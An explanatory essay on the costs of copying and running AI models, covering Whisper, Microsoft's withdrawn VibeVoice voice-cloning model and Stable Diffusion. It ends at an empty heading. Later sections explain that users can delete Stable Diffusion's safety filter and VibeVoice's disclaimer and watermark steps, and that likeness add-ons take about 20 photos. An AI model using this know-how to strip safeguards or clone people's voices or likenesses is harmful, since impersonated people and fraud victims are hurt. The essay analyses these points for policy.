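# How cheap copying spreads AI models, and what running them on personal computers changes

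## What it costs to make, copy and run a model

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer file full of numbers. Engineers call these numbers parameters, or weights when stored in a file. Training is the long computation that sets their values. A program that loads the file can write text, transcribe speech or draw pictures, depending on what the developer trained the model to do. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference.

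A model's spread beyond the people who built it, which economists call diffusion, depends on the costs of training, copying and running it. Training a large model costs the developer millions of dollars or more. Storing and moving each copy of the file costs very little. Every answer takes computation, so the running costs continue for as long as people use the model. Running a model on a laptop costs a cent or two an hour in electricity, but the largest models need data-centre equipment.

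Developers also choose how to give the public access to a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on its own servers, or a cloud company's, and answers requests over the internet. A model can be both open-weight and hosted. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, it put the model on its own chat website and posted the weights for download.

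### Why a copy costs almost nothing

A producer pays a fixed cost once, however many units it makes. A marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Carmakers have high fixed costs, and also high marginal costs because every extra car needs steel and labour. An e-book publisher's costs are almost all fixed. Economists use the term information good for a product, like an e-book, whose first copy is expensive and whose later copies are nearly free.

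Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian gave the standard account in *Information Rules* (1999), which describes information as "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce". Most of the cost is in the first copy, and most of that is sunk, meaning the producer cannot recover it if the product fails. There is no natural limit on how many further copies can be made. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian later remarked that textbooks had long assumed a fixed cost followed by a marginal cost of zero, although hardly any physical product fits that assumption because almost every factory has a limit on its output. Information goods normally do fit it. The closest physical parallel he found was the computer chip, where a plant costs several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars.

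Copying a digital file means reading a string of ones and zeros and writing the same string somewhere else. The result is exact, so a copy of a copy works as well as the original, unlike with photocopies or cassette tapes. Copying also leaves the original intact. *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2017) compares this to lighting one fire from another and calls such goods non-rival, meaning that one person can consume them without leaving less for anybody else. The paper puts more weight on this property than on low marginal cost, because ordinary price theory already covers a marginal cost of zero. The bigger change is that anyone who holds a file can reproduce it as cheaply as the firm that made it, unless law or technology prevents them.

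Advanced AI models, like television shows and books, take vast resources to create but cost far less to copy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, makes this comparison in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*. It cites a figure of about $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and expects this cost structure to favour a few large firms. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for AI work, by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

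If copies are free, the developer has to pay for training with money from another source. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) explain in *Bundling Information Goods* that a price near zero would let everybody who values the product have it, but would bring in nothing to cover development. Goldfarb and Tucker describe work by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, who argued that companies give away open-source code to sell things that go with it, such as hardware or consulting. The developer of an open-weight model can likewise sell inference, which every user of the model needs.

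### Why each answer costs something

Replaying a downloaded song costs almost nothing, but a model has to compute each answer afresh. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *LazyWeights* (2026) puts the work at two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model that uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token would therefore perform 54 billion operations per token, or 27 trillion for a 500-token reply.

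So Varian's capacity limits still apply to running a model. The world can hold any number of copies, but its chips and power supplies limit how many answers per second they can produce. A few lines of arithmetic show how hard it is to copy a model of a given size and how hard it is to run it.

### The arithmetic for 27 billion parameters

The size of the file comes first.

> File size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

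Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits it takes up 13.5 GB, though real four-bit files are slightly larger. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) lists 54 GB and 14.1 GB for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. At least some of the excess comes from scaling factors for blocks of weights, which a four-bit file also has to store. Figures from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, imply about 4.5 bits per weight for its four-bit file of a newer Google model.

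Download time follows directly.

> Download time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

The 13.5 GB file takes 18 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and the 54 GB file takes 72 minutes. The download is the only delay between a developer publishing such a model and someone on another continent having a copy.

A model's speed usually depends on how fast the computer's memory can deliver data, and hardly at all on how fast the processor can calculate. The weights sit in main memory, and the processor can hold only a small part of them at once, so the computer has to bring all of them across again for every token. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives typical figures for an ordinary desktop or server processor of about a trillion operations a second and about 50 GB a second arriving from memory. Such a processor would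 have to perform 20 operations on each byte to stay busy. A four-bit model requires only four, so the processor spends roughly four-fifths of its time waiting.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a computer can move from memory to processor, therefore limits how fast a model can run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) expresses this limit as a ratio.

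> Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A laptop's memory speed limits how fast it can generate text from the 13.5 GB file, and adding processing power doesn't raise that limit. A laptop that moves 100 GB a second can produce at most about 7 tokens a second, and one that moves 546 GB a second, which only expensive laptops do, can produce at most about 40.

| Bits per weight | File size | Download at 100 megabits/s | Ceiling at 100 GB/s | Ceiling at 546 GB/s |
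|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 1.9 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s |
| 8 | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 3.7 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 7.4 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s |

Whether 7 tokens a second is tolerable depends on the task. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, developers used to consider 10 tokens a second fast enough because people read at about that pace. Epoch AI calls that standard obsolete. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and software agents call a model many times in a row, so a user may wait for thousands of tokens that nobody reads.

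Several things keep real speeds below the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user. Nvidia's modest L4 card reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached 27%. The study attributes the H100's lower figure to the time the host computer spends issuing instructions to it, a delay that matters more as the card gets faster. For small models, the formula therefore overstates the speed of expensive hardware more than that of cheap hardware.

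Long conversations also take more memory and slow the model down. A model keeps a record of the text so far, the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 16.2 GB for the weights of the four-bit 27-billion-parameter model, slightly more than the formula gives, plus 1.4 GB of cache for a context of about 4,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the cache takes 11.2 GB and the total reaches 27.4 GB, which is too much for a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, though the shorter conversation fits. Reading 11.2 GB of cache along with the weights would also lower the maximum speed on the 100 GB/s laptop from about 7 tokens a second to 4.

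Running out of memory is much worse. The computer then has to fetch the bytes that do not fit from the storage drive again for every token. *LazyWeights* adds a term to the formula for this delay, equal to the number of those bytes divided by the drive's speed. If a laptop has 8 GB of memory free for the 13.5 GB file and its drive reads 5 GB a second, the remaining 5.5 GB adds 1.1 seconds to each token. Speed falls from about 7 tokens a second to less than one, which is too slow for most purposes.

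Speculative decoding can exceed the simple ceiling on speed. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together, so one pass through the weights can yield more than one token. According to Epoch AI, this can up to double the speed with no loss of quality.

The last cost is electricity. A laptop that draws 100 watts and produces 40 tokens a second takes just under seven hours to produce a million tokens. It uses 0.69 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 10 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A slower laptop with the same draw, at 7.4 tokens a second, would take about a day and a half and use 56 cents of electricity. The computer itself costs far more than the electricity in either case, though many people already own one for other reasons.

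### One user or many

Dividing memory bandwidth by a model's file size gives a ceiling on its speed, and this ceiling is higher in a data centre because the memory is much faster. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) does this calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model that occupies 38 GB at 4 bits. The ceiling is 10 to 11 tokens a second on an Apple M4 Max laptop with 400 GB/s of bandwidth, and about 90 on an H100, which costs twenty times as much and draws forty times the power. Taken at face value, these figures mean the laptop uses less than a quarter as much energy per token, because the H100 is only eight to nine times as fast.

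That comparison assumes one user on each machine, but hosting companies batch, which means they process many users' requests together. Patel and Singh explain that batching lets the chip use each weight for many tokens every time it reads that weight from memory. If extra users added no delay, the H100 in this example would match the laptop's energy per token at about five simultaneous users and use less than the laptop with more users. In practice, extra users add some delay because the chip must read a separate cache for each conversation. Still, batching is the main reason a hosting company can often produce a token more cheaply than a person running the same open-weight model at home. The main benefits of local inference, meaning inference on a computer the user owns, are privacy, independence from a provider, and no bill per request.

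### Quantization and mixture of experts

Two techniques strongly affect which models run on which computers, and each changes a different part of the arithmetic.

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the method rounds every weight to one of a few levels. It also keeps a scaling factor for each block of weights, which sets how far apart the levels are. Yvinec and Culliton liken it to saving a picture with fewer colours. Because the file is smaller, a 4-bit model takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, downloads in a quarter of the time and has a maximum speed four times as high. Patel and Singh point out that Nvidia needed two generations of data-centre chips to raise bandwidth about fourfold.

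Rounding the weights lowers a model's quality somewhat. It does the most damage when it changes the small share of weights that matter more than the rest, and some methods protect those. For Gemma 3, Google instead simulated the rounding during about 5,000 extra steps of training, with the original model's output as the target. Yvinec and Culliton report that this cut the loss of quality from four-bit rounding by 54%, as measured by how well the model predicts text. Nearly half the loss remained, but for many users that matters much less than whether the model fits on their computer.

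Quantization also takes little computing time, and people other than the developer can do it. Patel and Singh describe a method, GPTQ, that compresses a model of 175 billion parameters to three or four bits per weight in a few hours of chip time. Volunteers and small companies routinely quantize open-weight models and post the results, as Yvinec and Culliton acknowledge for Gemma. If a developer publishes only a large 16-bit file, other people will probably post smaller versions soon afterwards.

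An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The computer reads only the parameters used for that token, called the active parameters, so their number determines the speed. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and the total number of parameters still determines whether the model fits.

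Google's Gemma 4 family includes a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model of nearly the same size. The mixture-of-experts model has about 26 billion parameters and activates 3.8 billion of them, according to Google's *Gemma 4*; the dense model has 31 billion. At 4 bits they need similar amounts of memory, but by the formula, the mixture-of-experts model's maximum speed is about eight times as high. Google presents the mixture-of-experts model as the fast option and the dense model as the one for quality.

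| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | File at 4 bits | Read per token | Ceiling at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB | 6.5 tokens/s |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 13 GB | 1.9 GB | 53 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 7.4 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B (mixture of experts) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 198.5 GB | 8.5 GB | 12 tokens/s |

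Of the two Alibaba models in the table, Qwen3.5-397B reads less from memory per token than the 27-billion-parameter model, so it would generate text faster on any machine that could hold it. Few home computers can spare the 200 GB of memory it needs. A data centre can pool memory across many chips, so using more memory to reduce reading is worthwhile there. On a laptop, it is worthwhile only if the whole model fits. The larger model is not necessarily better either, since Alibaba Cloud reports that the newer 27-billion-parameter model beat it on all the major coding tests.

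### Free weights and restricted inference

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival and nobody can stop other people from using it. A published weights file comes close on both counts. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are instead "impure public goods", or club goods, because they do nothing without private complements, chiefly computing power and energy. They compare such models to a lighthouse that shipowners pay for through "light dues", and to a library that charges nothing for its books but has grown so vast that nobody can find one without hiring a guide. Only people who can pay the guide get to read the books. Whoever owns the chips can likewise charge for the use of an AI model, ration it or refuse it.

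The argument cannot rest only on the need for a complement, though. Broadcast radio is a stock example of a public good, although nobody can hear it without a radio. The example still works because radios are cheap, many firms sell them, and no broadcaster can take one away. The important question is whether users can supply the complement themselves, and for AI models the answer depends largely on size. Anyone with a good laptop can copy the 13.5 GB model, run it without an internet connection, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples), and no company can refuse them. Nearly everyone who wants to run the 198.5 GB model has to use somebody else's servers, so the argument from the library holds for that model.

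Tan and colleagues accept that smaller models run locally, but they object that a model on a laptop lacks much of what comes with a hosted service, such as connected tools, regular updates and guarantees that the service will stay up. That is a real drawback, but inconvenience is a weaker complaint than being shut out. Their point about development is harder to answer. The training data and methods often stay private when weights are published, so people who download a model can use and adapt it, but they are no closer to being able to train the next one, and the fixed cost of training stays the same.

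Publishing a model's weights can give customers a choice of suppliers, even if the model is too large to run at home. When a model is available only from its developer, that company can raise the price, withdraw the model or cut off a customer. NTIA mentions that incumbents might do this to start-ups that compete with them. When the weights are public, any firm with enough chips can offer the same model, so a customer turned away by one host can try another. However, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA that the large cloud companies host open models at present but are not obliged to.

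The costs of making, copying and running a model can limit quite different people. Meta could afford a $100 million training run that a university could not, and a cloud company can easily supply the 200 GB of memory that would stop a household from running a model. Explaining why a model has or hasn't spread widely requires finding out which of the three costs was the obstacle, and for whom.

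## Whisper and VibeVoice: speech models on ordinary computers

Speech models are small compared with language models. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 to turn speech into text, has at most 1.55 billion parameters. VibeVoice, which Microsoft released in August 2025 to turn text into speech, fits on a gaming graphics card. Both models cost little to copy and run. The only serious expense was training, which the developers had already paid for. OpenAI left Whisper available, while Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice less than two weeks after releasing it, when other people already had copies.

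### How OpenAI trained Whisper

Developers of speech recognisers had mostly relied on recordings with carefully checked transcripts, which are scarce. One project merged seven such collections to get 5,140 hours. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, instead gathered 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. Many of those transcripts were poor, hence the "weak supervision" in the title. Some were the output of other speech recognisers, so the team wrote filters to remove them. For instance, a person is very unlikely to write a transcript entirely in capitals.

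About 117,000 of the hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with an English translation. Whisper processes sound in 30-second pieces. Its encoder converts each piece into a numerical summary, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time. OpenAI trained five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and published the weights and the code for running them.

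The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of the earlier model wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. On other test sets, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average, although it had not trained on any of them. The team also sent 25 recordings to professional transcribers. Unaided transcribers beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and a service that combined people with software beat it by 1.15 points.

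English needed much less data than OpenAI collected. A medium-sized model trained on 8% of the hours had an average English error rate of 10.9%, compared with 9.9% for the same model trained on everything. The full dataset helped more in other languages, cutting the average error rate from 36.4% to 29.2%. When Radford and colleagues compared languages, they found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training data. A rival could have approached Whisper's English results with a fraction of the recordings, but matching it across dozens of languages would have taken far more work.

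### Whisper without a graphics card

The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote whisper.cpp, a C and C++ version of the software that runs Whisper. Changelog, a podcast that interviewed him in March 2023, describes it as a port, meaning that the model is the same and only the program around it is new. It came before his better-known llama.cpp, which runs language models (Willison, 2024). Whisper.cpp needs no other software libraries and can run on a computer's main processor alone. A user downloads the program and a file of weights, then runs the program on a recording.

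The project's documentation, as distributed with the free operating system Debian, lists the file size and memory use of each version. The sizes are in binary units, which are a few per cent larger than ordinary megabytes and gigabytes.

| Version | Parameters | File | Memory in use | Download at 100 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 75 MiB | 273 MB | 6 seconds |
| Base | 74 million | 142 MiB | 388 MB | 12 seconds |
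| Small | 244 million | 466 MiB | 852 MB | 39 seconds |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5 GiB | 2.1 GB | 2 minutes |
| Large | 1.55 billion | 2.9 GiB | 3.9 GB | 4 minutes |

These are 16-bit files. *Available Models*, a table of the Whisper family on the model hub Hugging Face, lists about 10 GB of graphics memory for the large version, so whisper.cpp needs less than half as much. Quantization shrinks the files further. Dario Balboni, a Hugging Face user, posted a 1.08 GB five-bit copy of the large model.

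Transcription also doesn't need much memory bandwidth. The output is short, because people speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second. A desktop processor that receives 50 GB a second from memory could read the whole 3.1 GB of the large model 16 times a second, and only the decoder has to run again for every token. The encoder needs more calculation, but on Apple's chips whisper.cpp can run it on a dedicated AI circuit, more than three times as fast as on the main processor.

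Gerganov's project includes a demonstration of the program running offline on an iPhone 13. The program also runs on Android phones, in web browsers and on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. According to the technical guide *Whisper.cpp & On-Device Speech*, a five-bit copy of the small English model transcribes faster than a person can talk on a three-year-old phone. Willison quotes a test on more expensive hardware, an Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip, in which the engineer Awni Hannun transcribed 12 minutes of audio in 14 seconds. Hannun used different software and a faster version of Whisper called turbo.

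### The leading open recognisers in 2026

Whisper no longer leads its field. The main public ranking is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard on Hugging Face. It compares the accuracy and speed of more than 60 systems on 11 datasets, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). The website gmagazine reports that Cohere, a Canadian company, took first place in March 2026 with Transcribe, which had an average error rate of 5.42%. Five weeks later IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B reached 5.33%, a result also listed in LLM Reference's *Open ASR*. Two more models, ARK-ASR-3B and MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, have since had lower error rates. The leaders are less than one percentage point apart, so gmagazine advises choosing by licence, language coverage and cost.

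None of these models needs special hardware. By the file-size formula, models of 2 to 3 billion parameters take up 4 to 6 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The most accurate designs attach a language model to a speech encoder, which slows them down. People who want speed can choose a simpler decoder and accept slightly more errors. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6b v3, one of the faster models, would take up only 1.2 GB, and Nvidia's *What are the most production-ready open speech recognition models for European languages* (2026) gives it an average error rate of 6.34% across 25 European languages.

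In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) found that closed, hosted systems were still ahead on long recordings. Two months later, Microsoft released an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters. *VibeVoice ASR* describes how it takes in an hour of audio at once and marks who spoke and when. A volunteer's conversion for Apple computers, *VibeVoice CoreAI*, runs the model at 11.1 times real time on an M4 Max laptop chip, so an hour-long meeting would take between five and six minutes to transcribe.

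### Private transcription and mass transcription

A company that hosts a speech recogniser receives every recording its customers want transcribed. It can link each recording to an account, keep a log and refuse to serve a customer. Someone who runs Whisper at home needs no account and leaves no log with OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot switch off or fix copies that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI trained an improved large model after the first release, only people who downloaded the new file got the improvement.

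Running speech models locally most clearly helps people whose recordings are confidential. A doctor can dictate notes about a patient, or a lawyer can transcribe a client interview, without sending the audio to another company and relying on its promises about storage. They still need to protect the laptop and the finished transcript. They may also need to correct errors. Early versions of Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect names for speakers, because many transcripts on the internet name people whom the audio does not identify. Radford and colleagues fixed this with a short round of fine-tuning, but similar mistakes are worth checking for, since a reader may well miss an invented name in a medical record or witness statement more easily than a gap.

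Local models also work without an internet connection, and they can help speakers of languages that commercial services neglect. Whisper's training data lacked 20 of the 102 languages in Fleurs, a standard test set. But a university department with some recordings of a neglected language can fine-tune the published weights without persuading a company to support the language, and Hugging Face has guides to doing this for Whisper and several newer models. The main obstacle is then the shortage of recordings and transcripts.

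The same low cost makes it easy to transcribe other people's conversations in bulk. Transcribing 1,000 hours of recorded phone calls would cost $360 at the hosted price in the technical guide, $0.006 a minute. At the speed Hannun measured, one desktop computer would finish in under 20 hours. If it drew 200 watts, the electricity would cost about 60 cents.

For an employer or a police force, saving $360 hardly matters. Keeping the work in-house matters more, because no outside company then sees the recordings or can object. Before automatic transcription, the tedium of listening to a large archive of calls partly protected it. Now the main obstacle is getting the recordings, so rules about who may record and keep calls have more effect than any rule a speech-recognition provider could enforce.

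### VibeVoice and its withdrawal

VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. The user can supply a sample recording of each speaker's voice for the model to imitate, a technique known as voice cloning. The Decoder's article *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reports that 24 listeners rated VibeVoice's speech above that of two hosted competitors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ElevenLabs V3. Microsoft ran the test itself, on eight scripts, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, the model's quality was comparable to that of paid services.

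Microsoft avoided part of the fixed cost of making VibeVoice by starting from Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model from Alibaba Cloud, and training it to work with heavily compressed sound. At 7.5 frames a second, 90 minutes of speech comes to about 40,500 frames, few enough for the model to handle in one pass. Another component turns the model's output into audio. Microsoft published two versions, named after the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter language models inside them.

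Even the larger version runs on a home computer. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, an eight-bit copy, used about 13.3 GB of memory on an Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card and produced 52 seconds of speech in roughly nine seconds. *VibeVoice CoreAI* generates speech at 2.37 times real time on an M4 Max laptop chip.

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub (*VibeVoice*, 2025). On 5 September, the company posted a notice there saying it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", which was research. Microsoft (2025) first wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident" about its use, so it might have returned. The company later changed the notice to say that it had removed the speech-generation code. On the documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, the installation instructions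 have been replaced with "Disabled due to widespread misuse".

Volunteers acted at least as fast. The group vibevoice-community (2025) backed up the project on 4 September, after Microsoft took the original down, and reports that the larger model's weights had been public since 26 August. *vibevoice-models*, another collection of copies, dates the removal to 5 September and lists an upload from the day before as the source of its file. By either date, the weights had been available for at least nine days. At 16 bits, the larger model is about 18 GB and takes 24 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, so a single home connection could have downloaded it more than 500 times in that time.

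### Why the copies stayed up

Taking down a web page stops new downloads from it but doesn't remove the copies people already have. Microsoft had no list of the people who had downloaded VibeVoice and no way to disable their copies. It had also released VibeVoice under the MIT License, a permissive licence that lets anyone who obtains a copy pass it on. LeeAeron, in *VibeVoice 7B*, justifies re-uploading the weights on this ground and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face. This is an uploader's interpretation that no court has had to endorse, but the licence's text supports it. Copies of the larger model were still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

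A re-hosted copy of VibeVoice preserves the model's documentation, which lists forbidden uses. The list rules out cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, whether for satire, ransom or getting past a voice-based login, but the model's MIT License contains no such conditions. Even if the list were binding, Microsoft would have to discover a violation and identify the person responsible before it could act, and people who run the model locally don't report their use to Microsoft.

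Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. In August 2026, Microsoft still offered the smaller model's weights (5.41 GB) on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face. A month earlier, its *VibeVoice* collection showed 35,100 recent downloads for that model. The smaller model can also clone voices, and vibevoice-community supplies the missing code.

| Part of VibeVoice | From Microsoft | From others |
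|---|---|---|
| Speech-generation code | Removed in September 2025 | vibevoice-community maintains a copy and has added fine-tuning |
| Larger model | Removed in September 2025 | Several copies on Hugging Face |
| Smaller model | Still available in August 2026 | vibevoice-community's code runs it |

Microsoft probably still put off some casual users, because anyone who wanted the larger model had to find an unofficial copy, decide whether to trust it and get it working without the developer's help. LeeAeron's copy had 64 downloads in a month, though other copies exist and nobody can count the private ones. These obstacles would hardly have hindered anyone set on fraud, who could also have used other models. The Decoder describes one of them, Resemble AI's Chatterbox, as running almost in real time in 5 to 6 GB of graphics memory. Another is VoxCPM, which OpenBMB's *VoxCPM documentation* warns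 could be misused.

Microsoft never restored the original speech generator, but it kept publishing speech models. In December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller generator that speaks only in preset voices. Microsoft cited the risk of deepfakes as one reason for the restriction and asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact its team. The restriction doesn't rely on instructions alone, because vibevoice-community found that Microsoft had left the parts needed for cloning out of the released weights. By July 2026 the preset-voice model had 649,000 recent downloads on Microsoft's page, more than 18 times as many as the older one. Leaving a capability out before release removes it from every copy, as long as nobody trains the missing part again. Microsoft did this late for voice cloning, since the earlier models could already do it.

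### Tracing a cloned voice

Microsoft referred to "widespread misuse" but named no victims and gave no count of cases. Its list of forbidden uses mentions ransom and voice-based logins, but those mentions date from the original release. They show what Microsoft feared and are not evidence that anyone had used VibeVoice for fraud. Tracing a particular fraud to the model would be hard, because the victim of a fake phone call often has no recording of it, and a recording does not ordinarily reveal which program produced the voice.

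Microsoft had planned for this with three safeguards: a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. The log can cover only requests that reach a server, so it misses everyone who runs the model at home. If the program around the model adds the disclaimer and the watermark, a user with the source code can delete those steps. A watermark that survived would identify VibeVoice as the source of a recording, but not the person who made it. It also would not show whether the model had run locally, because other companies host it too. Replicate, for example, offers it as *microsoft/vibevoice* for about 10 cents a run.

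Fraudsters do not need a local model either. Microsoft sells voice cloning as a hosted service, and Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* reports that the service needs only a few seconds of sample audio and works in over 100 languages. A hosting company can check who its customers are, close an account and search its records when the police ask. With a local model, investigators would usually have to find the computer first. This makes them more likely to solve cases involving hosted services, so counts of solved cases would probably understate how often fraudsters use local models.

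## Stable Diffusion: an image generator that could not be withdrawn

Stable Diffusion turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway developed it, and the start-up Stability AI supplied computing power. Just over a thousand researchers got access first, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). On 22 August 2022 Stability AI released the code and weights to everybody, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported the same day.

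Microsoft reconsidered its release of VibeVoice within two weeks. Stability AI, by contrast, wanted Stable Diffusion to spread. Other people made the main attempts to control it later, when nobody knew how many copies existed.

The "diffusion" in the name refers to an image-generation technique, not to the spread of models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which reduces the computation enough for a home computer to handle.

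### What it cost to make and to run

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, wrote on Twitter that training Stable Diffusion had taken 256 Nvidia A100 chips and about 150,000 chip-hours. That is a little over 24 days with all the chips running at once. He put the market price at about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 328*, also relies on Mostaque's tweets but gives about $300,000. The two figures could describe the same training run at rental prices of $4 and $2 per chip-hour. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI's rival image generator, DALL-E 2, had needed around a million A100 hours, which would cost $4 million at the higher rate.

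Other developers soon made such models cheaper to train. Clark reports that Mosaic, which specialises in efficient training, built a decent equivalent from scratch for $160,000 a few months later and for under $50,000 by May 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar* describes an image model with 1.16 billion parameters that cost $1,890 to train and performed competitively. So even if Stability AI could have deleted every copy of its model in 2023, a small company could have afforded to train a replacement.

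Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". The file was also small. An essay Willison recommended that week is titled *4.2 Gigabytes*, and a file of that size downloads in less than six minutes at 100 megabits a second. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists the graphics memory needed as 6.9 GB, and PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* had already reported that a gaming card would be enough.

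People who had no such card could use DreamStudio, Stability AI's own website, where about $12 bought roughly 1,000 prompts. At home the only running cost was electricity. A graphics card that draws 300 watts and takes ten seconds per picture would use about 12 cents of electricity to make 1,000 pictures, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price difference probably mattered less than the freedom to change things. Within six days of the release, by Willison's account, one user had made a rough 3D animation by running a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame with the prompt "3D render", and someone else had published instructions for running the model on an Apple laptop chip.

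### A filter that users could delete

In 2022, the hosted image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and DreamStudio blocked prompts that might lead to sexual or violent images, while the downloaded version of Stable Diffusion ran without restrictions, according to The Decoder. The downloaded version could also draw prominent people, which OpenAI did not allow in DALL-E 2, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 open-source alternative Stable Diffusion is now available*.

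Stability AI published a safety filter with the model. Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022), a summary of the company's announcement, describes an AI classifier that screened out undesired pictures and had settings that users could adjust. This classifier was a separate model that checked each finished picture, and the program showed a blank image in place of any picture it flagged. The classifier did not change Stable Diffusion's own weights, and anyone with the source code could delete the step that called it, as with VibeVoice's spoken disclaimer.

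Customers of a hosted service cannot turn off its filter. On a home computer, the filter works only for people who want it. It is still useful to a school, for example, that wants to avoid generating sexual images by accident, but it cannot protect other people from a user who wants to generate them.

A developer can instead leave an ability out of the weights, as Microsoft later did with voice cloning. But training an image model to regain a missing ability has become very cheap.

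### Small files that change a large one

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and produces another file as big as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. To adapt a matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original, and the program adds that product to the original when the model runs.

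> Numbers to train = r × (m + n), instead of m × n

Whoever does the training chooses the rank, *r*, which is a small number. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers. With a rank of 8, its add-on holds 16,000, or 1.6% as many. If the same ratio held across a whole 4.2 GB model, the add-on would take up about 67 megabytes and download in five seconds.

This makes variants cheaper to create as well as to copy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people make add-ons for a particular person's likeness with as few as 20 photographs, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. Those figures come from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials, not the researchers' own tests, and a gaming card with 24 GB is expensive. Even so, this is far less hardware and time than it took to train Stable Diffusion, which used 256 data-centre chips for 24 days.

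Most variants have nothing to do with abuse. People use add-ons to get a consistent drawing style or better pictures of subjects the base model draws badly. Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier count of more than 100,000 variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. An add-on works only with its base model, but so many people already have Stable Diffusion that this is hardly an obstacle.

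### Counting deepfake variants

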